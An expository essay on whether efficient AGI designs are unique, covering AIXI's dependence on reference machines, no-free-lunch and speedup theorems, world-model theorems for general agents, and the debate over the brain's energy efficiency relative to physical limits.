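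The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. It also changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. A predictor can correct a bad starting assumption because it receives the next observation whatever it predicted, but an agent learns an action's consequences only if it takes the action.

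Leike and Hutter use this gap to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and choose a reference machine on which a very short program simulates a world that is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI on this machine starts with a high probability that it lives in that world. While it does nothing, everything it observes fits that world as well as it fits a normal one, so the probability never falls. AIXI could test this by acting, but it does so only if the reward it can expect from doing nothing is close to zero.

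So for any version of the measure, some version of AIXI scores close to the minimum. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is a machine on which all policies tie for first place. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong machine, AIXI can stay with a policy that gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half right.

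An earlier theorem showed that AIXI is on the Pareto frontier when we compare policies environment by environment. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is on this frontier, so it doesn't rule out any of them. For any two different policies, some environment gives the first full reward from the point where they diverge and gives the second none.

Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine is a poor way to exclude unnatural machines, because bad machines can be close to the standard one. A dogmatic machine that abandons its policy only when expected reward drops below a thousandth needs 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction mostly requires describing the standard machine and the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. We would also still have to choose the standard machine.

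There are exceptions. AIXI predicts sequences well if it maximises only the next reward. And if an agent considers only worlds where it can recover from any mistake, its behaviour approaches the best possible as it looks further and further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes adding exploration as a common repair. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But the designer still has to choose how much the agent explores. Leike and Hutter point out that one explorer with a proven guarantee has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

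Hutter's AIXI*tl* makes AIXI computable by considering only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps, but it still needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for each decision. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argue that universal agents are inefficient, and propose adding shortcuts such as perception, planning, memory and attention, each adapted to the world we live in. Without these shortcuts, a search for the best explanation of a single million-bit image would have far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. They expect the additions to be so large that they would almost hide the universal core. They offer no measurements, but if they are right, theorems about the core leave out most of what determines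 how much computation an agent needs. Two agents could also share a core but have quite different shortcuts, or have similar shortcuts but different cores.

### No fastest program, or no better one

A problem may have no fastest program. Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem concerns problems with an unlimited range of inputs. Blum proved that for any computable amount of speedup, such as a factor of 1,000, there is a problem where, for every program that solves it, another program is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the series never ends. Hutter adds that the faster programs get longer and that no algorithm can produce the whole series. His own theorem avoids the difficulty by considering only programs with proofs.

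If AGI were such a problem, there would be no most efficient design, and every compute ratio would be meaningless. But Blum constructed his problems to have this property, and we have no reason to think that human-level tasks resemble them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list of tasks. Every program that passes the list takes a whole number of steps, and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, so at least one program must be the fastest, even if we never find it.

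The no-free-lunch theorems raise the opposite possibility, that no design is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the version for search in 1997. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. One searcher opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the right box first, then the middle one if the right box held a coin and the left one if it didn't. Each finds two coins in two of the eight arrangements, one coin in four, and none in two. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because knowing what the opened boxes held doesn't help predict what is in the others.

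The same holds for any finite number of boxes and any set of possible contents, provided that every arrangement is equally likely, no searcher opens a box twice, and performance depends only on what the searchers find. A similar result holds for learning. Of all the possible ways to sort examples into two classes, half of those that fit the examples seen so far put the next new example in the first class and half put it in the second. If all the ways are equally likely, no learner can beat a coin toss on new examples.

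Applied to AGI without restriction, these theorems would imply that all designs are equally good, the most extreme form of the many-designs view. The usual reply is that real problems have regularities, an assumption built into the Legg-Hutter measure, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. The theorems also leave out computing time, so two searchers that open the same boxes count as equal even if one takes a million times as long to decide which to open.

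For AGI, the no-free-lunch theorems therefore show only that any proof that one design is best must assume something about the tasks. That assumption might favour one design or many. Suppose we learn that only one of three boxes holds a coin, and that it is never the left one. Opening the left box is now a waste, but starting with the middle box may still be as good as starting with the right one.

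### How many short programs can there be?

The argument from simplicity also needed the premise that there are few short methods. Algorithmic information theory has a bound of this kind. If the shortest program that prints a particular output *x*, such as a long string of digits, is *K* bits long, the bound limits how many programs of at most *K* + *c* bits can print *x*.

Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. In an encoding where no program is the beginning of another, the chance of getting a particular program of *l* bits is 2^−*l*. Let *P* be the chance of getting any program that prints *x*. If there are *M* programs of at most *K* + *c* bits that print *x*, each contributes at least 2^−(*K*+*c*), so

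*M* × 2^−(*K*+*c*) ≤ *P*

Levin also proved that *P* is at most 2^(constant − *K*). The reason is that a likely output always has a short description. One can write a program that keeps track of which outputs are likely and gives the likeliest ones the shortest codes, so if *P* were much larger, *x* would have had a program shorter than *K*. Together, the two inequalities give

*M* ≤ 2^(*c* + constant)

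The constant depends on the programming language but not on *x*.

For *c* = 100 bits, less than 13 typed characters, the bound allows about 10³⁰ programs, multiplied by two to the power of the constant. Most of them may be trivial variants. If we add the instruction "ignore the next 80 bits" to the shortest program and follow it with any 80 bits, we get 2⁸⁰ programs that all do the same thing in the same way. The bound counts each of them separately, so we can learn little from it about how many programs are essentially different.

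It also measures program length, not running time. A program that tries every order of a list until it finds the sorted one can be shorter than merge sort, but with 20 items it might have to try more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. The bound also covers only programs with identical output, and two machines can pass a test for AGI with different answers. If the test has 1,000 questions with 10 acceptable answers each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable answer sheets, and the bound applies to each one separately. Many short programs could therefore pass the test, each with different output.

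### What a proof of uniqueness would need

Uniqueness proofs exist for very simple tasks. Suppose we want to find a name in an alphabetical list of seven, each look shows us one name, and we want to minimize the number of looks in the worst case. One look can handle a list of one name. Each further look doubles the number we can handle and adds one, so two looks can handle three names and three looks can handle seven. After the first look, the remaining two can handle at most three names, so there must be at most three names on each side of the name we look at first. Only the fourth name meets this condition. The same argument determines the later looks, so halving the list each time is the only method that never needs more than three looks.

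This proof assumes a fixed set of tasks. If half of all requests were for Smith and we cared about the average, it might be better to look at Smith first. A proof about AGI would need to specify both the tasks and how often each one comes up.

It would also need a measure of the resources a method uses. Here that measure is the number of looks. On a tape, reaching a name means passing all the names in between, so halving travels about half the list, then a quarter, then an eighth, and in the worst case goes about as far as reading straight through. Two quite different methods would be about equally good if we measured distance instead.

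Another requirement is a lower bound that the best design nearly reaches, like the limit on how many names three looks can handle. No one has come close to proving such a bound for AGI. Multiplying tables of numbers is a far simpler task with an exact specification, yet more than thirty years after Strassen's discovery, Hutter wrote that nobody knew whether any method could do it in a multiple of *n*² log *n* steps.

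Finally, someone would have to prove that every design near the lower bound has the same structure. Sorting meets the other three requirements but not this one. Searching a list meets it only when we allow very little extra work. With a million names and a maximum of 20 looks, every method is a form of halving, as we saw, though the first look can fall on any of 48,576 names near the middle. At a cost ratio of 2, which allows 40 looks, we can instead check the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th names and so on until we pass the one we want, and then start halving. This never takes more than 39 looks. A proof about only the most efficient design would therefore not show how many others fall within a cost ratio of 2. For AGI, the closest results are theorems showing that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, meaning information from which we can extract its predictions of what its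 actions will do.

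## What every general agent must contain

We can use theorems of this kind to infer what an agent must contain from what it can do. If every agent that performs well has some part X, then no design without X can perform well, however many resources it uses, so we can rule those designs out. How many designs this excludes depends on how specific X is. For example, we would exclude almost no designs by proving that every general agent needs a memory, but nearly all of them by proving that every one needs a transformer.

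### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. Their regulator receives the system's state and selects an action. The state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An outcome that never varies has zero entropy, while a fair coin toss has one bit.

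Suppose a room is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat it, leave it alone or cool it. With the right action in each state, the room always ends up at 20 degrees. A regulator that chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes could make the outcome more predictable by always taking one of them, so the best regulators never choose this way. They might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but that adds complexity for no gain. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

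In this example the rule mirrors the room. But if we add a button that brings the room to 20 degrees from any starting point, the simplest perfect regulator always presses the button and ignores the state of the room, so it would be odd to call it a model. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a forum post, calls the main result "correct but trivial".

Low entropy is also a strange definition of success. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish succeeds only on some days, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day, so it counts as better. Another comment sketches a way to define the outcome so that minimising its entropy maximises expected benefit, but its author concedes that the 1970 proof doesn't work with that definition.

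### A repair based on memory

John Wentworth thought the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives conditions under which an agent does have to build a model. The agent first sees some data and stores something about them in memory. A later input determines which task it faces, and it must then act using only its memory and that input.

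Suppose a driver studies a map on Monday that shows which of four roads are open. On Tuesday, without the map, a dispatcher names one of the roads, and the driver has to take it if it is open and go round if it is closed. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible maps. If the driver's memory has fewer than 16 possible states, at least two maps leave it in the same state. Those two maps differ on some road, and when the dispatcher names that road, the driver will make the wrong choice for one of them. A driver who never makes a mistake therefore needs at least 16 memory states, or four bits. If there are exactly 16, each map has its own state, so the memory contains the whole map. If the dispatcher always named the first road, one bit would be enough.

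Wentworth's general result has the same form. It assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its memory holds nothing superfluous, and that every difference in what the data imply about the system changes the best action in some task. Under these assumptions, the memory must contain exactly the probability of each possible state of the system, given the data.

Readers of the post applied this to neural networks, treating the training data as the information that comes first, the weights as the memory, and each new input as the task. One reader pointed out that real training data may not be varied enough for every difference to matter, in which case the network would have to store only what had affected its performance so far.

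### Selection theorems

Wentworth proposed a research programme around such results in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem states which kinds of agent natural selection, training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. It might concern the form of an agent's goals or whether the agent has a world model. A companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, lists the repaired regulator theorem as an example.

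In another example, the best agents with internal state lie on the Pareto frontier of several utility functions, whereas under the standard theory they would maximise a single one. *Selection Theorems* acknowledges that this result reveals very little about world models or internal architecture. The result also shows only that any agent of a different form is worse than some alternative, not how much worse, which we would need to know to count efficient designs.

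### Reading causes off decisions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) examine whether an agent must know what causes what to cope with changes in its environment. They represent the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its causes. The agent makes one decision, which does not influence the environment. The environment can change through interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or hiding an observation, and through random mixtures of interventions. For each change, the agent must find a decision rule with low regret, meaning that its expected benefit is close to the best possible.

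Suppose storms occur on 80% of days, and an agent bets at even odds on whether there will be one, without seeing anything first. If we intervene to prevent each storm with probability *q*, the chance of a storm falls to 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so an optimal agent bets on a storm until *q* reaches 0.375, where the chance is one half. Someone who didn't know how common storms are could vary *q*, see where the agent switches its bet, and calculate the original storm rate as 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

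We can use the same method to find causes. Forcing the barometer to a low reading leaves the switching point where it was, because barometers don't cause storms, but lowering the air pressure moves it.

Richens and Everitt prove that an optimal agent's decisions under all such mixtures determine the whole causal network behind its utility, except in finely balanced environments where some variable makes no difference to expected utility. When the agent has a small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that regret, and the recovered network may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

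The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, which is a severe restriction. It doesn't cover a robot that moves a chair, because moving the chair changes the room where the robot acts next.

### Reading the world off goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *General agents need world models*) is about agents that change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer.

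The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent never chooses at random, and it has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Now suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. We don't know this, but we can give the agent goals and watch what it does. The procedure goes as follows:

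1. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start with action A and then get through the door at most *k* times in 50 attempts, or start with action B and get through more than *k* times. It has to return to the door after each attempt.
2. Record only its first action, which commits it to one of the two.
3. Repeat with higher values of *k* until the agent changes from B to A.
4. Divide that value of *k* by 50 to estimate how often the door opens.

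For *k* = 34, "at most" has a 43% chance of success and "more than" has 57%. For *k* = 35, the chances are 55% and 45%. An optimal agent therefore switches to "at most" at 35, and 35 ÷ 50 gives exactly 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 has more freedom, but at *k* = 33 the chances are 32% and 68%, so choosing "at most" would give it less than half the best possible chance. It can switch only at 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate lies between 0.68 and 0.72. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a full table of what the agent's actions do.

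Let *p* be the true probability and *p̂* the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the first action is another. With *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.42 ÷ 50), or about 0.09. This is looser than the 0.02 we just found because it has to hold in every case. For the same door, the largest possible errors are:

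| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Making the goals a hundred times as deep reduces the error to a tenth. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on deep enough goals. But it needn't know much about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound on the error at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 would be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of the door opening.

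An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. If all its actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so we can't learn from its choices how likely those effects are. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of those probabilities from such an agent.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all of the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But they had built the agents to learn a table of transition probabilities and plan with it, so the test shows only that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, and the proof is the only evidence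 that it works for agents of other designs.

The proof depends on peculiar goals. Choosing between "at most 34" and "more than 34" is a bet on the door's probability, so an agent that succeeds must in effect know it. A machine could be good at cooking, programming and driving but bad at such bets, and if AGI means passing a list of ordinary human tasks, the theorem might not apply to it. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they don't identify a set that resembles ordinary work. Some of the proof's other assumptions also fail in the real world. For example, an agent that smashes a vase can't return to the earlier state.

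### Extensions and apparent counterexamples

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents that sometimes choose at random must also contain a world model, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between "at most" and "more than" always has a 50% chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance. It could therefore pass all of these tests with δ = 0.5 and know nothing. For our door at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that never chooses at random. The paper also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be good at and extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment.

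*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement to do well on average over a set of bets. Suppose one side of a bet has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side with probability *w* loses a fraction 0.75*w* of the best possible success rate. If it loses at most 5%, it picks the worse side at most 6.7% of the time, so it must know which side is better. If the odds are 51 to 49, an agent that always picks the worse side loses less than 4%, so an agent can be competent without knowing which side is better.

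When an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden worlds can look the same to it, so its behaviour can't show which one it is in. But Nayebi proves that its memory must distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different predictions on the bets it faces. For example, a card player who bets on the next card has to remember which cards have already been dealt.

Some successful agents seem to have no model. Valentino Braitenberg described small vehicles that steer towards a lamp because each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Such a vehicle has only one goal and would fail at almost any other, so it isn't a counterexample to the newer theorems. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. It proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as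 having a model. But if every successful agent can be interpreted this way, the interpretation doesn't rule out any successful design.

How much an agent needs to know also depends on the kind of generality we ask for. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their table of transitions gives the chance that the lamp is on and the room is warm after some action, but it doesn't show whether the lamp warms the room. Nayebi adds that such a table generally isn't enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

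### Required content and required implementation

These theorems are about information that we can recover from an agent's behaviour or that its memory must hold. They don't specify the agent's architecture, its learning rule or the resources it uses. In the 20-state environment, one agent could store 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities and use them to plan whenever it gets a goal. Another could have a lookup table with the right action for every goal and history. If the two agents always act alike, the procedure extracts the same world model from both.

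The table needs far more resources than the planner. A subgoal can name any set of the 100 combinations of state and action, with one of three deadlines (now, at the next step or eventually), so there are about 3.8 × 10³⁰ goals with a single subgoal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Nobody could build the table, but the theorem applies equally to it and the planner.

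For the same reason, the 2025 theorem doesn't exclude model-free learning, which is reinforcement learning without an explicit predictor. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, but they prove only that any training method that produces such an agent must also produce a world model, even if nobody planned it. A builder can still use model-free training, so the number of available designs stays the same.

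Nayebi's work comes closer to a uniqueness result. If two agents' memories contain no unnecessary distinctions and their regret approaches zero, they must make the same distinctions wherever their decisions depend on them, up to an invertible recoding. Whether trained networks actually become alike in this way has to be measured. An invertible recoding loses no information, but it can require a great deal of computation. Suppose one agent stores two prime numbers of 300 digits each and another stores their product. They have the same information, because the product has only one factorisation. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The first agent is therefore far more efficient at a task that requires the primes themselves.

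### What an efficiency theorem would add

An efficiency version would limit the agent's memory and computation. It might state that any agent with failure rate δ at depth *n* that uses at most twice the minimum memory and computation must store its world model in a certain form and plan with a certain method. Designs that did anything else would then need more than twice the minimum, and N(2) would fall.

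Wentworth's repair is only partial, because it requires the memory to hold nothing superfluous. With exactly four bits, the driver's memory has to match the 16 maps one to one, although there are still about 2 × 10¹³ ways to assign maps to memory states. A fifth bit could store something else, such as the answer to the dispatcher's most frequent question. Storing facts and storing answers are different ways to build an agent, and 25% more memory is enough to allow a mixture of the two. The repair also does not account for the computation needed to turn the memory into an action.

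The existing theorems don't limit the resources each design needs to learn a world model, so they could even support the many-designs view. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Suppose that learning the model takes every design 100 units of resources, and that everything else takes one design 5 units and another 50. The totals are 105 and 150, a ratio of 1.43, so both designs count towards N(2) despite the tenfold difference in everything but the model. If one design needed 1,000 units to learn the same model, it would no longer count. The theorems establish only that an agent must have the model, so they don't settle which of these cases is closer to the truth.

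## Whether physical limits force an efficient design to resemble the brain

Unlike the theorems about world models, physics limits how energy-efficient an agent can be, at least on ordinary computers. Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for renting the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most AI computing, thinks this leaves builders little choice of design. His forum post *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain already works close to the physical limits.

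His second premise is that the brain's learning algorithms are simple. If both premises are true, engineers can copy the brain's method, and no very different machine could do the same work with far fewer resources. Practical AGI would then have brain-like hardware and circuits, and people would have to educate it roughly as they do a child.

Cannell uses the same two questions to explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. On his account, Yudkowsky sees the brain as complicated and wasteful, so builders have little to learn from it. Hanson sees it as complicated but efficient, so the easiest route is to scan a brain and copy it without understanding it. A fourth possibility is that the brain uses a simple method wastefully, in which case builders could keep the method and improve everything else.

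### The cost of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The laws of physics don't allow two different pasts to merge completely. Some trace of the old value has to pass into the surroundings, and it does so as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer described this cost in 1961. The minimum is

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing *n* bits costs at least *n* times as much, as a critical essay in the journal Inference explains in setting out the standard derivation. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites an experimental verification of the principle from 2012.

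With 10 watts, a brain can therefore erase at most about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits a second. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used this kind of calculation to put an upper bound on the computing power needed to match a brain. David Wolpert, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorems, expects the method to give a large overestimate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its signals. He expects this process to be far less efficient than the theoretical limit allows, although some other processes in living cells are very efficient.

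### Closing a gap of 34 million

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. If the brain spends Cannell's 10 watts on 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, each event uses 10⁻¹³ joules, about 34 million times Landauer's limit.

Cannell replies that erasing one bit is the wrong comparison, because a synaptic event involves much more. The gap depends on what we think such an event has to include:

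| What each event must include | Minimum energy (joules) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 34 million |
| Switching one bit reliably | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 620,000 |
| An analogue multiplication with 5-bit precision | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4,000 |
| An analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 62 |
| Sending one bit along 1 mm of ordinary wire | 10⁻¹³ | 1 |

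The second row allows for reliability. An energy barrier keeps a bit in its state, but heat can push the bit over the barrier. If the barrier is *E*, the chance of an error is about e^(−*E*/*kT*). With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, this is one half, so the bit is useless. The chance falls to about 2% with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), and to about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ with 1 electronvolt. Ordinary chips turn the whole barrier energy into heat when they switch a bit, so with a 1-electronvolt barrier they use about 54 times the limit.

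But the laws of physics don't require them to waste it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the forum user DaemonicSigil, points out that a machine can recover part of the barrier energy when it erases the bit. It can also spread the energy needed for reliability over many bits. If one bit needs a safety margin of 50 *kT*, erasing 100 bits together takes about 50 *kT* + 100 *kT* ln 2, or 1.2 *kT* per bit. These methods are generally slower, and the equipment that controls them also uses energy.

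Precision makes a bigger difference. An analogue device represents a number by a quantity, such as how many charged particles cross a membrane. If *N* particles cross on average, the count varies randomly by about √*N*, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes roughly 256² = 65,536 particles. Cannell's estimate uses 100,000 particles, at 0.1 electronvolts each. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles needed. He cites measurements showing that some synapses average about 5 bits, which would need 64 times fewer particles than 8 bits. He answers that synapses vary and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

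Cannell also notes that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic signal. The match is striking, but it shows how synapses work, not how multiplication has to work. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's analogue one. This figure counts only the bits that the multiplication must erase, and a real circuit has many more parts.

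Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the energy a real circuit would need using CMOS, the technology of ordinary chips. They assume that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors, so it would use between 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, not counting the wires. Cannell's figure of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules falls inside this range, so it is reasonable for ordinary hardware, but a very good digital circuit might need several hundred times less.

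### What it costs to move a bit

Cannell attributes the rest of the gap to wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy needed for one bit. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre for reliable signals and 10 femtojoules for noisy ones, close to what chips use. In a forum comment he multiplied this by an average distance of about a millimetre per synaptic event, which accounts for all of the 10 watts. The post instead uses the brain's total length of wiring and gets only 0.1 to 1 watt, plus another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. By that count the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum.

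Yet thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why chips still use so much. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than they need to.

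Avoiding this loss would take a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks that several such devices are sound in principle, and researchers have built laboratory versions of some. He doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

An entrant in a prize contest for checking Cannell's post calculated a counterexample, in which a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz travels through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. The entrant used the maker's figure for signal loss and assumed that all the noise comes from heat. The cable would turn 0.906 watts of the signal into heat, and the output could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/180 of the lower of Cannell's two figures. Coaxial cable is far too thick to use in a chip, so the result doesn't show how to build a better one. But if the calculation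 is right, the supposed minimum isn't a law of physics. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

Cannell says he meant only conventional computers, which discard the energy of each signal, not every machine that physics allows. This restriction makes his claim much more plausible, but the claim now depends on how computers are engineered, which can change.

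Even conventional chips may be able to surpass the brain's energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for such chips is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the ceiling in about 20 years. The brain's 10¹⁴ events a second on 10 watts amount to 10¹³ events per joule. If each event does the work of one chip operation, the ceiling is 470 times the brain's efficiency. If each does the work of ten, which is about the most Cannell allows, the ceiling is 47 times the brain's efficiency. Ho and colleagues intend their estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and a synapse also stores its weight and learns, which a chip's arithmetic unit doesn't do.

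### Memory next to arithmetic

The best physical reason to imitate the brain is the energy needed to fetch weights. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, an operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 150 femtojoules, while reading a single bit from a chip's main memory uses about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes about 530 times as much energy as using it once.

Cannell estimates that moving all the weights of a brain-sized network 3 centimetres takes almost 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids moving the weights by keeping each one in the synapse that uses it, so only the signals have to travel.

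Cannell himself describes another way to save energy, which is to run many copies of a network on the same hardware. A brain-sized network would need about 1,000 GPUs just to hold its weights, but these could run 1,000 copies of it at once. If each weight is fetched once for all the copies, the 300 kilowatts come to 300 watts per copy. He puts the total at about a kilowatt per copy, which is still a hundred times what a brain uses. This method doesn't help someone who wants only one copy, such as the builder of a robot, but it suits a company that serves thousands of customers at once.

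Storing weights beside the circuits that do the arithmetic is also a choice of hardware, and a design doesn't include the chip it runs on. The same transformer could run on GPUs or on chips that compute inside their memory. Even if physical limits pushed every builder towards brain-like chips, several designs could still run on them.

### A machine the size of a building

The human brain had to evolve within the limits of what the body could feed and carry, and of what would fit through the birth canal. A data centre has none of these constraints. A machine that needed a thousand times as much power as a brain would use 10 kilowatts, which a business might gladly pay for.

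How much energy use affects the number of efficient designs depends on electricity's share of the total cost. Suppose a system costs 100 units to run, half for chips and half for electricity. A rival that needs equally expensive chips but only a hundredth of the electricity costs 50.5. The cost ratio is 1.98, so both designs count towards N(2) despite the hundredfold difference in energy use. If electricity made up 90% of the first system's cost, the ratio would be about 9.2.

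For now, energy may not be the main constraint. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter calculates that the world's entire power supply, less than 5 terawatts, could run at most 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. The same commenter considers GPU production by far the current bottleneck. A reader of the original post doubted that hardware as efficient as the brain has to come first, and thought the first step was finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. Those algorithms could run inefficiently at first.

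A machine can also run faster by using more power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain that uses 10 watts at the speed of neurons would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts at the speed of a chip. He argues that the faster versions would overheat in a space the size of a skull. A larger machine could spread the heat out, but its signals would have further to travel.

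### When the hardware changes

The best design for neurons may not be the best design for chips. For a convolution with a filter of 3 × 3 weights and an image of 200 × 200 points, a chip stores 9 weights and uses them 40,000 times. A synapse is fixed in place, so a brain would need 360,000 synapses and would have to learn the same filter again at every position. An engineer who copied the brain too closely would give up this weight sharing. Cannell accepts that it helps artificial networks learn faster and that it is difficult or impossible for brain-like hardware.

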